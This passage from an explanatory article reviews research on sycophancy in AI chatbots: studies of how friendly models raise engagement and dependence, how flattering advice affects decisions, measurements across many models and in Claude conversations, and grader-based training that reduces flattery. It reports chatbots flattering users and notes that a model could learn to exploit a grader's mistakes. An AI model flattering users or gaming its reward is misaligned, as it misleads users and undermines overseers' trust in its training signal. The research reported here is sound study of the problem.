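Ratings go up and down for many reasons, and some people would land in the last group by chance, so we can't conclude that chatbots made 23% of people dependent. The difference between the randomized groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used the friendly models instead of the cold ones, one more ended up in that group, a difference of about four percentage points. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

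Over the whole month, people still rated the friendly models more engaging (by 7 points) and more likeable (by 5). A company comparing the two would see higher ratings and more demand for the friendly one, the same pattern that makes a feed look successful. But the friendly models didn't improve people's emotional health or reduce their loneliness, and people didn't find them more helpful. The company would have seen a sign of the problem if it had looked at how the ratings changed from week to week.

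That also affects OpenAI's plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction. Much of the advantage of friendliness would disappear if the company measured how much people enjoyed the conversations after a month, but it would remain or grow if the company measured how much they wanted to come back.

Both liking and wanting peaked at a moderately friendly setting rather than the friendliest one, which fits the curve for sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less friendly than that peak, and that models had been getting friendlier since 2023. Training on approval could explain that trend, but so could deliberate choices about how a product should sound. The experiment used models that the researchers had made friendly, so it can't show what approval training would have produced.

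### Useful despite the flattery

Approval still has value as a reward. People usually dislike an answer that ignores their question or contains code that won't run, and as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down generally means something went wrong. A model that learns to avoid those reactions becomes more useful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o and found it more useful and enjoyable, but making the models more sycophantic had the opposite effect. So newer models can win approval without extra flattery.

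The same experiment provides the strongest evidence against fears about sycophantic advice. People said which way they were leaning before each decision, and talking to an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people leaning opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen, as it would if sycophancy simply reinforced people's leanings. The ordinary chatbots also made people somewhat more accurate on tasks with right answers. The more sycophantic chatbots narrowed the gap hardly at all, but they didn't push people significantly further apart than if they had decided alone.

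Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn something from the facts and counterarguments and discount the flattery. Suppose a chatbot always rates ideas one star too highly. A user who knows this can subtract a star and still learn which ideas are better. If the chatbot starts adding two stars, the user will overrate ideas by one star until they notice the change. The narrowing was larger among people who used AI at least weekly, which is consistent with this explanation.

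These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. A sycophantic adviser may be worse than a frank one but better than none, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbot advice with no advice. The chatbot also had useful information to contribute in their tasks. When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot has only one side of the story and can often add little except a judgment about who is right.

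The wording of the question raters are asked probably matters for training, as it does for surveys about feeds. In Kirk and colleagues' study, friendliness raised a model's ratings for being engaging and likeable but not for being helpful, so a company that rewarded only helpfulness would have had less reason to make the model friendlier. Rewarding only helpfulness isn't a complete solution, because Cheng and colleagues found that supportive answers also got higher ratings for quality.

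### Current models and attempts to fix them

Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another, so there is no single figure for how common it is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes tests of whether a model repeats the user's preferred answer, how quickly it gives up its position under pressure, and whether it validates people too much.

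In the broadest recent comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. By this measure, sycophancy had not significantly increased or decreased since 2024.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in real conversations instead of test messages. The company sampled a million conversations with its Claude models from March and April and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, and it doubled when people pushed back against the model's answers.

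Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations in which people pushed back in similar ways. During training, the model produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave. In a test that began with real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. It also improved on topics the new training hadn't covered. Anthropic notes that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training.

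This method removes the user's approval from that part of the reward. If the grader follows a fixed description that penalizes flattery, the model gains nothing by flattering users or changing what they want. The model could still learn to exploit mistakes in the grader's judgment, and people at the company have to decide what good advice is. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), describes a related step, a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

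A company that makes its model less sycophantic may lose some user approval. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people were least satisfied with the version of the model that stuck to correct answers. OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when A/B tests look good, which could mean rejecting a model that users prefer.
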